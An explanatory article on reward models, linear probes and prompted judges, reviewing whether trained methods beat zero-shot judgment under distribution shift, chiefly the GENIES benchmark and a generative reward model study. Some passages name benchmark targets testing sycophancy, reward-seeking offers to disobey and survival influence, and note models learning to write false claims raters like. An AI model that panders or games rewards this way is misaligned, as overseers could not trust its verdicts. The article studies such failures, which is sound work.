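# When no trained reward model beats zero-shot judgment under distribution shift

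## Reward models, probes and zero-shot judges

A reward model scores an AI system's response to a prompt, or picks the better of two responses. Developers use its verdicts to train language models by reinforcement learning, to select the best of several answers, and to check a system's work. Most reward models begin as ordinary language models, which developers then train further on examples that people have labelled. Developers can also get verdicts from a language model without this further training. Researchers call this zero-shot judgment, because the model gets no examples ("shots") of the task.

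The extra training usually helps on new examples that resemble the labelled ones, but results are mixed on examples that differ from them. In some experiments, no trained model did better than the same or a similar model with no task training. In others, the trained models did clearly better.

### Training on easy examples

Overseers have to care about how a reward model handles unfamiliar examples, because people can reliably label only some of what they want it to judge. An annotator can check whether a grocery list adds up to a healthy meal, but hardly anyone can judge a plan for "sweeping advances in AI safety research" with the same confidence. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) uses these two instructions to motivate training only on examples whose labels developers trust and relying on the model to generalize to the rest.

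If people label the hard cases anyway, models can copy the labellers' mistakes or learn to write false claims that raters like, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Another option is to break a hard task into pieces that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses several such schemes and finds it unclear whether they work for open-ended research tasks.

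The source is the labelled data a method trains on, and the target is the different data researchers test it on. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the two, such as a change in difficulty, subject, language or response style.

Researchers can't score verdicts on cases that nobody can label, so they test on cases whose answers they know and use those labels only for scoring. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, train a classifier on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and test it on solutions to school mathematics problems. This approach has a weakness, which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests. A model can do well on all of them by imitating human judgment, which may not help on tasks beyond human ability.

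### The Bradley–Terry model

The labels usually come in pairs. For a prompt $x$ there is a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model has to learn a score $r(x,y)$ that puts the chosen response higher. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

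Suppose a model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 for the human choice. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.18 when the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.82 when it doesn't, so the mistake moves the weights more than four times as far.

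The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding 10 to a reward model's scores for two responses doesn't change the comparison between them, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, which an ordinary two-class classifier can also learn to do. The experiments can therefore compare very different methods by counting how often the response each one picks matches the label. Guessing between two responses would score 50%.

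### Four ways to get a verdict

The usual reward model is a language model with its next-word prediction layer replaced by a small linear layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. In a full fine-tune, developers update every weight in the network. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, developers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Both methods can change the network's internal computations as well as its output. Developers commonly make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, though Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that further passes sometimes help.

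A fine-tuned judge keeps the word-predicting layer. In *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the model receives an instruction, the user's input and two responses, and training raises the probability of the letter that names the better response. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first built judges with prompts alone, then with supervised fine-tuning and more recently with reinforcement learning. *J1* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to write out its reasoning before it decides, with an extra reward for consistent verdicts when the two responses trade places.

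A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers, and leaves the model unchanged. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations of one middle layer over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns one weight per dimension, 2,048 in all for the smallest network. A probe this simple can succeed only if the network already represents something close to the answer, which it often does. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, separates correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning about 80% of the time. The choice of layer matters. Li and colleagues gained 5.8 points on one network by using an earlier layer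 instead of the last.

A prompted judge is an instruction-tuned model that is given a description of the task but no further training. A widely copied prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore their order and length, and end with a code for the winner or a tie. The judge isn't trained on the source data, so it cannot overfit to it, but the choice of prompt wording can bias a comparison. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better one.

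### What "zero-shot" means

Papers use the term for several different measurements, and the differences are large enough to reverse a result.

One of them is the probability of the response itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and the average log-probability of a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

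Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so text that the model predicts easily has low perplexity. The zero-shot baseline in GENIES picks the response with the lower perplexity. It doesn't prompt the model to judge quality, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a clumsily worded correct one.

Another approach asks the model a question and computes a score from its next-token probabilities. Canavan and colleagues end the prompt with a question such as whether a sequence of commands is suspicious, and subtract the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" tokens by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" tokens. When each answer is a single token, the two scores rank examples identically, because the log difference is the log-odds of the ratio. If "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" 0.10,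 the ratio is 0.75 and the difference is 1.10. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.38, the ratio is 0.51 and the difference is 0.05. A judge that outputs only the more likely word would answer "Yes" in both cases, so its output would not distinguish them.

That word is the remaining kind of zero-shot verdict, and the model can give it immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026) tests models both ways, with a limit of 10 tokens for the immediate answer and 8,192 for the reasoned one. After reasoning, the token probabilities are no longer informative because, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains, the model has already committed to a verdict in its reasoning and the verdict token only repeats it.

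Reading a verdict from the model's first token is also different from letting the model write and then parsing its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, showed response pairs to small open models in both orders. On 924 pairs, a model would have begun with something other than a verdict letter. When forced to give a letter on those pairs, it reversed its verdict with the order 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when it could write first. But accuracy differed between the two methods by less than one point in seven of ten conditions and by at most 6.7 points. The choice of method therefore looks fairly harmless for comparing trained and zero-shot judges, which mostly concerns accuracy, but it does affect measurements of bias.

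Whether a trained probe beats zero-shot judgment depends heavily on whether the zero-shot baseline is response probability or a prompted verdict. Li and colleagues trained probes on frozen vision-language networks of several sizes to score real image captions above altered ones, then tested them on three benchmarks of human preferences. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter network's probe picked the right answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the network's own response probabilities. On another, the 32-billion-parameter network's probe scored 59.9%, compared with 64.6% for the same network acting as a prompted judge. The two comparisons use different benchmarks and network sizes, but those differences probably do not explain the reversal, because response probability stayed near chance on all three benchmarks at every size.

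Response probability is not always the weaker measure, though. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models of that period on grammar and plausibility. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences generally worked at least as well as asking the model which was better English. A likely reason is that language models learn to predict well-formed text, while the more helpful of two answers need not be the more predictable.

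The best way to read a model's judgment can depend on how that judgment is scored. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate single responses from 1 to 5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a strictly higher rating in only 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%. The model's probabilities break such ties, and using them instead of a 1-to-10 rating raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 points. But the probability of "yes" was clearly worse than the model's written rating at matching people's numerical ratings, because it clustered near 0 and 1. A finding that training does worse than zero-shot judgment therefore applies only to the way the experimenters read that judgment, and any other way needs its own test.

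### Broad earlier training

A zero-shot judge is still a trained model. If it is instruction-tuned, its developers have already trained it on requests across many subjects, and often on human preferences as well. When such a model, with only a prompt, beats a reward model trained on a few thousand mathematics pairs, the result compares broad earlier training with narrow later training. The judge's earlier training may have covered a target that the reward model's source data did not.

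If the reward model is a fine-tune of that same instruction-tuned model, it started with the same advantages, and a lower score suggests that the narrow training damaged or masked something useful. Girrbach and colleagues' results show signs of this. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, no longer followed prompts that asked for a bare rating or a yes or no, and specialised judges in general did not surpass general-purpose models. The earlier training also affects the resulting reward model, since Malik and colleagues report that reward models built on different post-trained versions of one model family end up with different abilities. Canavan and colleagues use a language model without instruction tuning, so their zero-shot baseline relies only on general pretraining and is easier to beat.

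### Three claims to keep apart

The experiments bear on three claims that are easy to run together:

- A trained method loses accuracy under shift.
- A trained method falls below zero-shot judgment on the target.
- Every trained method in the experiment falls below zero-shot judgment on the target.

If a probe scores 90% on unseen source examples and 75% on the target, its score drops by 15 points. Training the probe was still useful if zero-shot judgment scores 70% on the target.

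Loss under shift is also hard to measure because target datasets differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a judge that answers in text on the same data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The scalar model scored higher on new examples from the training source, 69.3% to 66.8%, but lower on RewardBench, a standard benchmark with different data, 74.1% to 80.0%. Both models scored higher after the shift, presumably because RewardBench is easier, but their ranking reversed. Neither is a zero-shot baseline, so the result shows which kind of training generalized better but not whether training improved on zero-shot judgment.

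A trained method falls below zero-shot when it scores lower on the target distribution, so the result depends a good deal on how strong the zero-shot baseline is. The claim that no trained method beats zero-shot is the hardest to support because a single counterexample refutes it, and its weight depends on how many methods the experimenters tried and how different they were. The claim can also hold on one shift and fail on another. Averaged over 15 curated shifts in GENIES, most trained methods score slightly higher than the baseline.

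All three claims assume that the trained method never saw labels from the target. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) doesn't meet this condition, because it trained its probes on labelled examples from LLMBar, the benchmark it tested them on. LLMBar has an adversarial part in which the worse answer is made to look better. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human label 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations matched it 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the removal of surface cues such as length. This is good evidence that the judges' activations carry information that their verdicts leave out, but it is no evidence about transfer from another source.

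## GENIES: shifts on which no trained method beat the untrained baseline

In November 2023, Clymer and colleagues published an unusually broad test of how well reward models generalize from their training data to other data. Nobody can check a reward model's verdicts in the case that matters most, so they built analogous tests from tasks with known answers. They reason that a reward model that generalizes from simple mathematics to university problems is more likely to cope with still harder instructions, and they compare this approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

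GENIES covers 69 distribution shifts, and its main model is LLaMA-30B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023 without instruction tuning. Training helped slightly on average. But of the 15 shifts with published results for each method, there were two on which every listed method either matched the untrained model or did worse.

### The shifts

Every dataset consists of instructions with two responses each, and the reward model has to pick the one that follows the instruction. Most pairs have one plainly good response and one plainly bad one. ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely, 11 come from existing collections, and the rest mix the two, usually with ChatGPT writing the bad responses. An undergraduate checked samples from seven datasets and agreed with 94% of the labels on average. Agreement was 61% on one of them, where the task is to predict which of two Reddit comments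 got more upvotes. The student also flagged 3 of 21 programming problems as flawed, including one whose code comments revealed the bugs.

Clymer and colleagues call most of their shifts "extreme", meaning only that the source and target are far apart. The two may differ in the skill involved, difficulty, response quality, language, or how closely they resemble internet text. One example is training on Python problems and testing on US history.

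The other shifts, called "probing" shifts, each test for a particular mistake. In one, the better response is always shorter in the source and always longer in the target, so a model that has learned to prefer short answers will fail. In another, the target instructions offer the responder $100 or some other reward for disobeying them.

Clymer and colleagues picked 15 of the 69 shifts as the GENIES benchmark, aiming for a diverse set on which standard fine-tuning generalized poorly. A shift could enter the benchmark partly because a LoRA adapter happened to do badly on it, so the benchmark is biased against LoRA. The averages over larger groups of shifts are less biased.

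Training sets are small, at around 650 examples. A method may look at only one target example at a time, so it can't find clusters in the target data. The rules also restrict generating extra training examples.

### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A low score on the target can mean that the training method failed or that the model was never able to do the task. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues estimate how well LLaMA-30B could do on each target. They train it on up to 650 examples of the target type with several methods and take the best accuracy, which they call target-tuned capability. LoRA gave the best result on 81% of targets. When a target contains a giveaway, such as a phrase that always accompanies the right answer, they measure capability on a version without it.

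Let $S$ be a method's accuracy on the target after training on the source, $Z$ the accuracy of the untrained baseline there, and $T$ the target-tuned capability. Elicitation (El) and differential elicitation (DE) are then

$$\text{El} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}.$$

Two published results illustrate these measures. After training on mathematics, a LoRA adapter scored 65.0% on a dataset about personality traits, where the baseline scored 87.2% and capability was 100%. Elicitation is 65% and differential elicitation is −22%, so the training hurt performance. After training on code, an adapter scored 42.4% on a dataset called wrong_arc, where the baseline scored 18.4% and capability was 95.2%. Elicitation is 45% and differential elicitation is +25%. The positive score means only that the adapter beat the baseline, as its accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

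Capability is close to 1 on most targets, so differential elicitation is usually close to the plain difference in accuracy. The capability figure is only an estimate, because training on the target can teach the model a skill it lacked, as Clymer and colleagues suspect happened with two kinds of puzzle.

### The untrained baseline

The baseline is the perplexity rule, which picks the response that is more predictable under the base model and involves no prompted judgment. It works better than it sounds because, as Clymer and colleagues observe, there are far more ways to get a question wrong than right, so a bad answer tends to be harder to predict. The rule fails when the instruction asks for something that internet text rarely contains. For example, the wrong_arc dataset asks for incorrect answers to science questions, but the correct answer is usually still more predictable, so the baseline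 picks the requested incorrect answer only 18% of the time.

Putting five solved source examples in the prompt and applying the same rule makes almost no difference. Few-shot accuracy correlates with zero-shot accuracy at 0.94 across shifts.

### How the trained methods work

Two of the methods, LoRA and prompt-tuning, learn by gradient descent. Clymer and colleagues trained the LoRA adapters for 100 steps of 32 examples each, about five passes through the data. The adapters usually converged within 50 steps and then started to overfit, so the researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and kept the one with the lowest evaluation loss. Prompt-tuning keeps all the model's weights fixed and learns a short series of input vectors that are placed before the text.

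The remaining methods look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to following instructions.

**Mass Mean Shift** works with attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-30B has about 3,100 of them.

1. Run every source response through the model, with its instruction, and record the output of each head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a small logistic classifier to tell good responses from bad ones. Keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate and discard the classifiers.
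3. For each remaining head $h$, with output $a_h$, subtract the average output on the $n$ rejected responses $y_i^-$ from the average on the preferred ones $y_i^+$:

$$d_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a_h(x_i, y_i^{-})\right].$$

4. For a target pair, subtract the second response's output from the first's in each head and take the cosine similarity with $d_h$. If the average over the 48 heads is positive, the first response wins.

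Suppose a head had only two outputs, averaging (3, 1) on good responses and (1, 1) on bad ones. Its direction is (2, 0), because the second output has the same average for both. If a new pair differs by (1, 2), its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.45, which favours the first response. Researchers still use difference-of-means probes of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses them to find and remove directions in a reward model's activations that track response length.

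**Linear Artificial Tomography** (LAT) also takes a difference of means, but over the hidden states of the 16 most useful layers instead of head outputs. Clymer and colleagues tried it with two prompts. The first is the plain text that Mass Mean Shift uses. The second asks the model to consider how far the responder follows the instruction, and LAT uses the activations just after the words "followed the instruction".

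**Contrast Consistent Search** (CCS) uses no labels. It appends a question about whether the responder followed the instruction, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then searches for a direction that turns the two activations into probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ that behave like those of a statement and its negation. The usual loss is

$$\left(p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

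The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the second penalizes assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The direction the method finds is meant to represent truth, but other features that flip between "Yes" and "No" could satisfy the loss equally well.

Clymer and colleagues built **Contrastive Representation Arithmetic** (CRA) by combining the contrasting answers of CCS with the labels of Mass Mean Shift. For a preferred response, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, so subtracting the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations should leave the difference between the two words plus the difference between true and false. For a rejected response, the word difference is the same but the truth difference has the opposite sign. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the word difference and doubles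 the truth difference.

### Average results

The figures below are average differential elicitation, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the 15 benchmark targets when the method trains on target-type data.

| Method | 15 benchmark shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 7% | 14% | 86% |
| LAT, plain prompt | 9% | 1% | 13% | 84% |
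| CRA | 9% | 3% | 10% | 85% |
| LAT, question prompt | 4% | −3% | 11% | 80% |
| CCS | 4% | −20% | 16% | 53% |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% | 94% |
| Few-shot prompt | 1% | 2% | 0% | 61% |
| Zero-shot baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Random guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% | 50% |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% | 84% |

A method that matched target-tuned capability on every benchmark shift would score 48%. Mass Mean Shift therefore achieved a quarter of the possible improvement and LoRA a twelfth. LoRA learns best when there is no shift, at 94%, but loses that advantage under distribution shift.

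Random guessing matches the baseline on average across the 15 benchmark shifts, so the baseline is not strong there. It is much stronger on the extreme shifts, where guessing scores −24%. That puts the baseline at around 74% accuracy if capability is near 1, and prompt-tuning and one version of LAT fall below it.

A high score after training can mostly reflect what the untrained model could already do. LoRA averaged 85% elicitation on the extreme shifts, but that was a gain of only 7 points, so the untrained model already elicited about 78%. On the probing shifts, LoRA averaged 53% and the untrained model 44%. Some gains were still substantial. After training only on Python problems, LLaMA-30B judged US history answers with 84% accuracy, compared with a baseline that works out at about 66%.

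Training also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Clymer and colleagues sorted verdicts into five bands of confidence and measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.49 for the zero-shot baseline, 0.37 for LoRA and about 0.30 for the methods that take differences of activations. An overseer who needs to know which verdicts to distrust might accept slightly lower accuracy to get a smaller gap, though 0.30 is still large.

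### Results shift by shift

The averages hide large differences between individual shifts. The rows are ordered from the targets where the baseline is strongest to those where it is weakest, relative to the score for random guessing. LAT is the version with the plain prompt.

| Source → target | Random | LoRA | Mass Mean Shift | LAT | CCS | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpaca_mmlu → raven_matrices | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
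| code_easy → code_hard | −0.28 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| us_history_textbook → us_history_fiction | −0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.27 |
| alpaca_mmlu → spanish_output | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| raven_matrices → us_history | −0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| alpaca_mmlu → ranking_logic | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| alpaca_easy → alpaca_hard | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.25 |
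| alpaca_mmlu → sycophancy_mimicry | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| alpaca_mmlu → reward_seeking | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| alpaca_mmlu → truthful_qa | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| alpaca_mmlu → survival_influence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| math → change_my_view | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| alpaca_mmlu → wrong_arc | 0.36 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
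| alpaca_low_quality → alpaca_high_quality | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| alpaca_short → alpaca_long | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The source in the top row, alpaca_mmlu, mixes everyday instructions with exam questions, and the target is Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern. Every method scores below zero. Random guessing is right half the time, so if capability is 1, then $0.5 - Z = -0.28$ and the baseline's accuracy is 78%. On the same assumption, CRA scores 71%, Mass Mean Shift 70%, LAT 68%, LoRA 61% and CCS 51%. If capability were 0.9, the baseline would be at 75% and LoRA at 60%, so the conclusion depends little on the assumption.

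Clymer and colleagues highlight that LLaMA-30B reached 75% on these puzzles after training on easy ones, and they present this as moderate generalization from easy to hard. The same calculation casts doubt on that interpretation, since the untrained model seems to have been at least as accurate on the same puzzles. This is probably because completing a pattern is close to what a language model already does when it predicts text.

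In code_easy → code_hard, the responses are programs with different numbers of bugs. CRA ties with the baseline, while LoRA scores 6 points below it, Mass Mean Shift 9 and LAT 24. A text predictor may well have an advantage here too if buggy code is less predictable than working code. The flaws the undergraduate found in the programming data are a reason to put less weight on this row than on the one above it.

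Two more rows are close to ties. On ranking_logic, which asks for the order of several materials by density, the best method gains 0.05. On reward_seeking, which includes offers of $100, no method gains more than 0.03 and all perform at chance. Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. For example, the accuracies that Clymer and colleagues report for wrong_arc imply that random guessing should score 0.33 there, but the breakdown lists 0.36.

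The breakdown leaves out prompt-tuning, few-shot prompting and LAT with the question prompt. One of them could have beaten the baseline on the Raven puzzles or the hard programs, although their low averages on the extreme shifts make a large win unlikely. The rows in the breakdown average 8% for LoRA and 14.5% for Mass Mean Shift, but the published averages are 4% and 12%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The leading methods rank in the same order with either set of averages.

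On wrong_arc, the scores for LoRA, Mass Mean Shift, LAT and CRA are also all negative, but here the baseline and LoRA both keep choosing correct answers after an instruction to give incorrect ones. The baseline is right 18% of the time, and LoRA's score of −0.09 puts it at about 10%. CCS scores above the baseline, at 0.38, because it is close to guessing, which scores 0.36. Reversing LLaMA-30B's judgments would have been the best way to use it on these responses, but nobody could know that without labels from the target distribution.

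Something similar happens in the bottom eight rows, where the baseline is at or below chance. Random guessing averages 0.22 over those rows, more than LoRA (0.09), LAT (0.17), CRA (0.10) or Mass Mean Shift (0.20). Only CCS does better, at 0.28. The largest number in the table, 0.63 for Mass Mean Shift on alpaca_short → alpaca_long, is mostly due to the baseline getting nearly every pair wrong. LoRA does too, because it learned from the source that shorter is better. Mass Mean Shift is about 11 points above chance.

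Nearly all of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA comes from two shifts, alpaca_long and sycophancy_mimicry, which is one of several tests of whether a model panders to the user. On the other 13 shifts, both methods average 0.10. Shifts were chosen for the benchmark partly because LoRA did poorly on them, so the lead is weak evidence that reading activations generalizes better than fine-tuning.

Training helped on other shifts. On nine of the 15, at least one method beat both the baseline and random guessing by more than 0.05, and Mass Mean Shift alone did so on six. But the best method varied by shift, and a developer without target labels could not tell which to choose. Training on US history in textbook style improved judgments of the same subject in fiction by about 0.25 with three methods, and training on English instructions helped with Spanish answers. Training could beat even a strong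 baseline, so a general rule that training fails when zero-shot accuracy is high cannot explain the Raven and code results.

The choice of source can matter more than the choice of method. Clymer and colleagues give raw accuracies for eight further LoRA results, selected to show that models with good transfer elsewhere still fail on probing targets. LoRA is below the baseline in five of them. After training on Raven puzzles, it scores 13% on questions that invite a common reasoning error, compared with 37% for the baseline. The same training gives 94% on sycophancy_mimicry, compared with 52% for the baseline. When the source is the general mixture alpaca_mmlu, LoRA scores only about 42% on that target. Oddly, training on abstract puzzles leads to a better score on a sycophancy target than training on ordinary instructions, so a failure with one source does not show that the method itself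 fails.

The failure of five methods on the Raven puzzles, rather than just one, adds less evidence than it might seem. Mass Mean Shift, LAT and CRA all subtract average activations, and CCS barely works on this data even without a shift. Clymer and colleagues also found that the gains of most methods rise and fall together across the benchmark, and they infer that the methods rely on similar representations. If those representations don't suit a target, most of the methods will fail on it.

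### Shared mistakes

The trained models often fail where the baseline fails. Across the shifts, the correlation between LoRA's target accuracy and the baseline's is 0.7. LoRA picks the same response as the baseline in 70% of target examples and the correct response in 66%. Clymer and colleagues note that LoRA would have scored higher if its task had been to predict the zero-shot baseline's choices.

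If LoRA and the baseline made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only 50% to 56% of examples, for any baseline accuracy between 50% and 70%. Some of the extra agreement comes from targets that are easy or hard for both. But it also appears within single datasets, where LoRA is usually less accurate on the examples that the baseline gets wrong.

This needs an explanation, because a reward model doesn't inherently score likely text higher. Its final layer starts with random weights, and swapping the labels during training would reverse its rankings.

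LLaMA-30B can do nearly all of the tasks after training on the target, and its target-tuned capability has almost no correlation (below 0.07) with its accuracy after training on the source. Clymer and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the baseline's accuracy just reflects which tasks the model can do.

They then tested whether the reward models learn to prefer the more likely response as a shortcut. Choosing that response is right 78% of the time on the sources of the extreme shifts and 67% on those of the probing shifts, so the models could learn to do it. If they do, they should copy the baseline's mistakes more closely on shifts where the baseline was more accurate on the source, but the two were only weakly correlated (0.2).

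Clymer and colleagues also used many of the benchmark's targets as sources, including ones on which the more likely response is usually wrong. The correlation between the baseline's accuracy and the trained model's then disappeared. It should have become negative if the models had learned to use likelihood, because they would now have preferred unlikely responses. The test isn't decisive, because some of these sources are so narrow that a model could learn a few telltale words instead. In the sycophancy data, for example, the preferred responses often share the same wording.

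Clymer and colleagues find it more plausible that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model. Training on ordinary instructions might then teach a reward model to favour the kind of helpful, agreeable writer common online. Such a writer usually follows instructions, which would explain the good results on US history, but does not give wrong answers on request. They call their evidence for this weak, and it is, because it consists mainly of tests that count against rival explanations. The idea fits wrong_arc well but explains much less about the Raven puzzles, where the likelihood rule was right about 78% of the time and training made the model depart from it.

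### Larger and later models

Clymer and colleagues also tested LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and an open imitation with 3 billion. On the extreme shifts, larger models gained more over the zero-shot baseline from training. On the probing shifts, accuracy after training did not improve with size, and the mistakes of trained and untrained models overlapped more as the models grew. If larger models were learning to ignore likelihood, one would expect that overlap to shrink. The range of sizes is narrow, and all of these models are far weaker than current ones.

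The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that reward models still generalize poorly, especially those that output a score instead of text. It describes a model trained to check steps in mathematical solutions that generalized to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. This is evidence that accuracy falls under distribution shift, but it doesn't show whether the untrained model would have done any better.

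Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 15 shifts with an instruction-tuned model as a prompted judge. Such a judge would probably do far better than the likelihood rule on wrong_arc and reward_seeking, because it would be asked directly whether the response did what the instruction said. Zero-shot judgment would then be harder to beat on the targets where LLaMA-30B's baseline was weakest. The judge's accuracy on the Raven puzzles is harder to predict, because the likelihood rule was already strong there and Hu and Levy's results on grammar show that asking a model for a verdict can be less accurate than comparing probabilities.

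## One instruction-tuned model, prompted and trained

The main GENIES model had no instruction tuning, and its zero-shot baseline was a rule about which response is more predictable. A developer is more likely to start from an instruction-tuned model and has to decide whether to fine-tune it or only prompt it. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, October 2024) compares both approaches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in July 2024. That model is now far behind the frontier, but every method in the experiment started from the same weights, so the differences in results come from the prompting and training.

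The prompted judge lost to most of the trained models on data like their training data. On other data it beat some of them and lost to others, and under one distribution shift it beat them all.

### The trained methods

Two of the trained models output scores. One is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and the other is PairRM, which reads both responses together. A third model, GenRM, is a fine-tuned judge that immediately gives the letter of the better response.

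The remaining judges write out their reasoning before they give a letter. Mahan and colleagues trained two of them with a procedure called STaR (self-taught reasoner), in which a model learns from its own attempts:

1. Prompt the model to compare two responses, explain its reasoning and end with a letter.
2. Check the letter against the label.
3. For the version called STaR-SFT, fine-tune the model on the reasoning that led to correct letters and discard the rest. For STaR-DPO, put a correct attempt next to an incorrect one on the same pair, and train the model to make the correct attempt relatively more likely. This second kind of training is direct preference optimization (DPO).
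4. Repeat with the updated model on a new third of the data, for three rounds in all.

The last judge, the Rationalizer, trains on explanations of why the preferred response is better. A model writes these explanations after seeing both responses and the label.

### General preferences as the source

The first source was UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. On new UltraFeedback pairs, the Bradley–Terry model, PairRM, GenRM and STaR-DPO all scored 73% to 74%, and the prompted judge scored 67.8%. GPT-4 labeled the UltraFeedback pairs, so part of this gap may reflect preferences specific to GPT-4, which a prompted Llama model has no way to learn.

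The target was RewardBench, which has Chat, Chat Hard, Reasoning and Safety subsets. STaR-DPO reached 81.9% after two rounds and 82.6% after three, and GenRM scored 78.9%. Mahan and colleagues give the prompted judge's score as 75.2% in one place and 77.8% in another. Their separate results for reasoning and other questions fit the higher figure, which would put GenRM only about one point ahead of the prompted judge.

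The Bradley–Terry model and PairRM both scored below GenRM. According to the abstract, the best trained judge scored 10% to 45% higher than Bradley–Terry models on unfamiliar data. These percentages appear to be relative, because the abstract's other comparisons match the results only if they are relative. If so, the Bradley–Terry model scored about 75% on RewardBench, which is equal to or slightly below the prompted judge's score.

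STaR-DPO matched or beat the other methods on every subset. Its clearest lead was on Safety, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for PairRM, the best of the models that don't reason first. On the other three subsets, GenRM did about as well as STaR-DPO.

In one example from the paper, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names two and the other names three. The prompted judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed, while STaR-DPO chose the one that followed the instruction. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes this kind of mistake to Bradley–Terry models, arguing that if most preferred responses in the training data are detailed or polite, such a model will reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. In the ocean example, which is only one case, a judge without this kind of preference training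 made the same mistake after reasoning.

### Mathematics, code and logic as the source

The second source, UltraInteract, contains only reasoning problems, so most of RewardBench is further from it. On new UltraInteract pairs, the models that don't reason first scored about 94%, STaR-DPO 90.2% and the prompted judge 68.8%.

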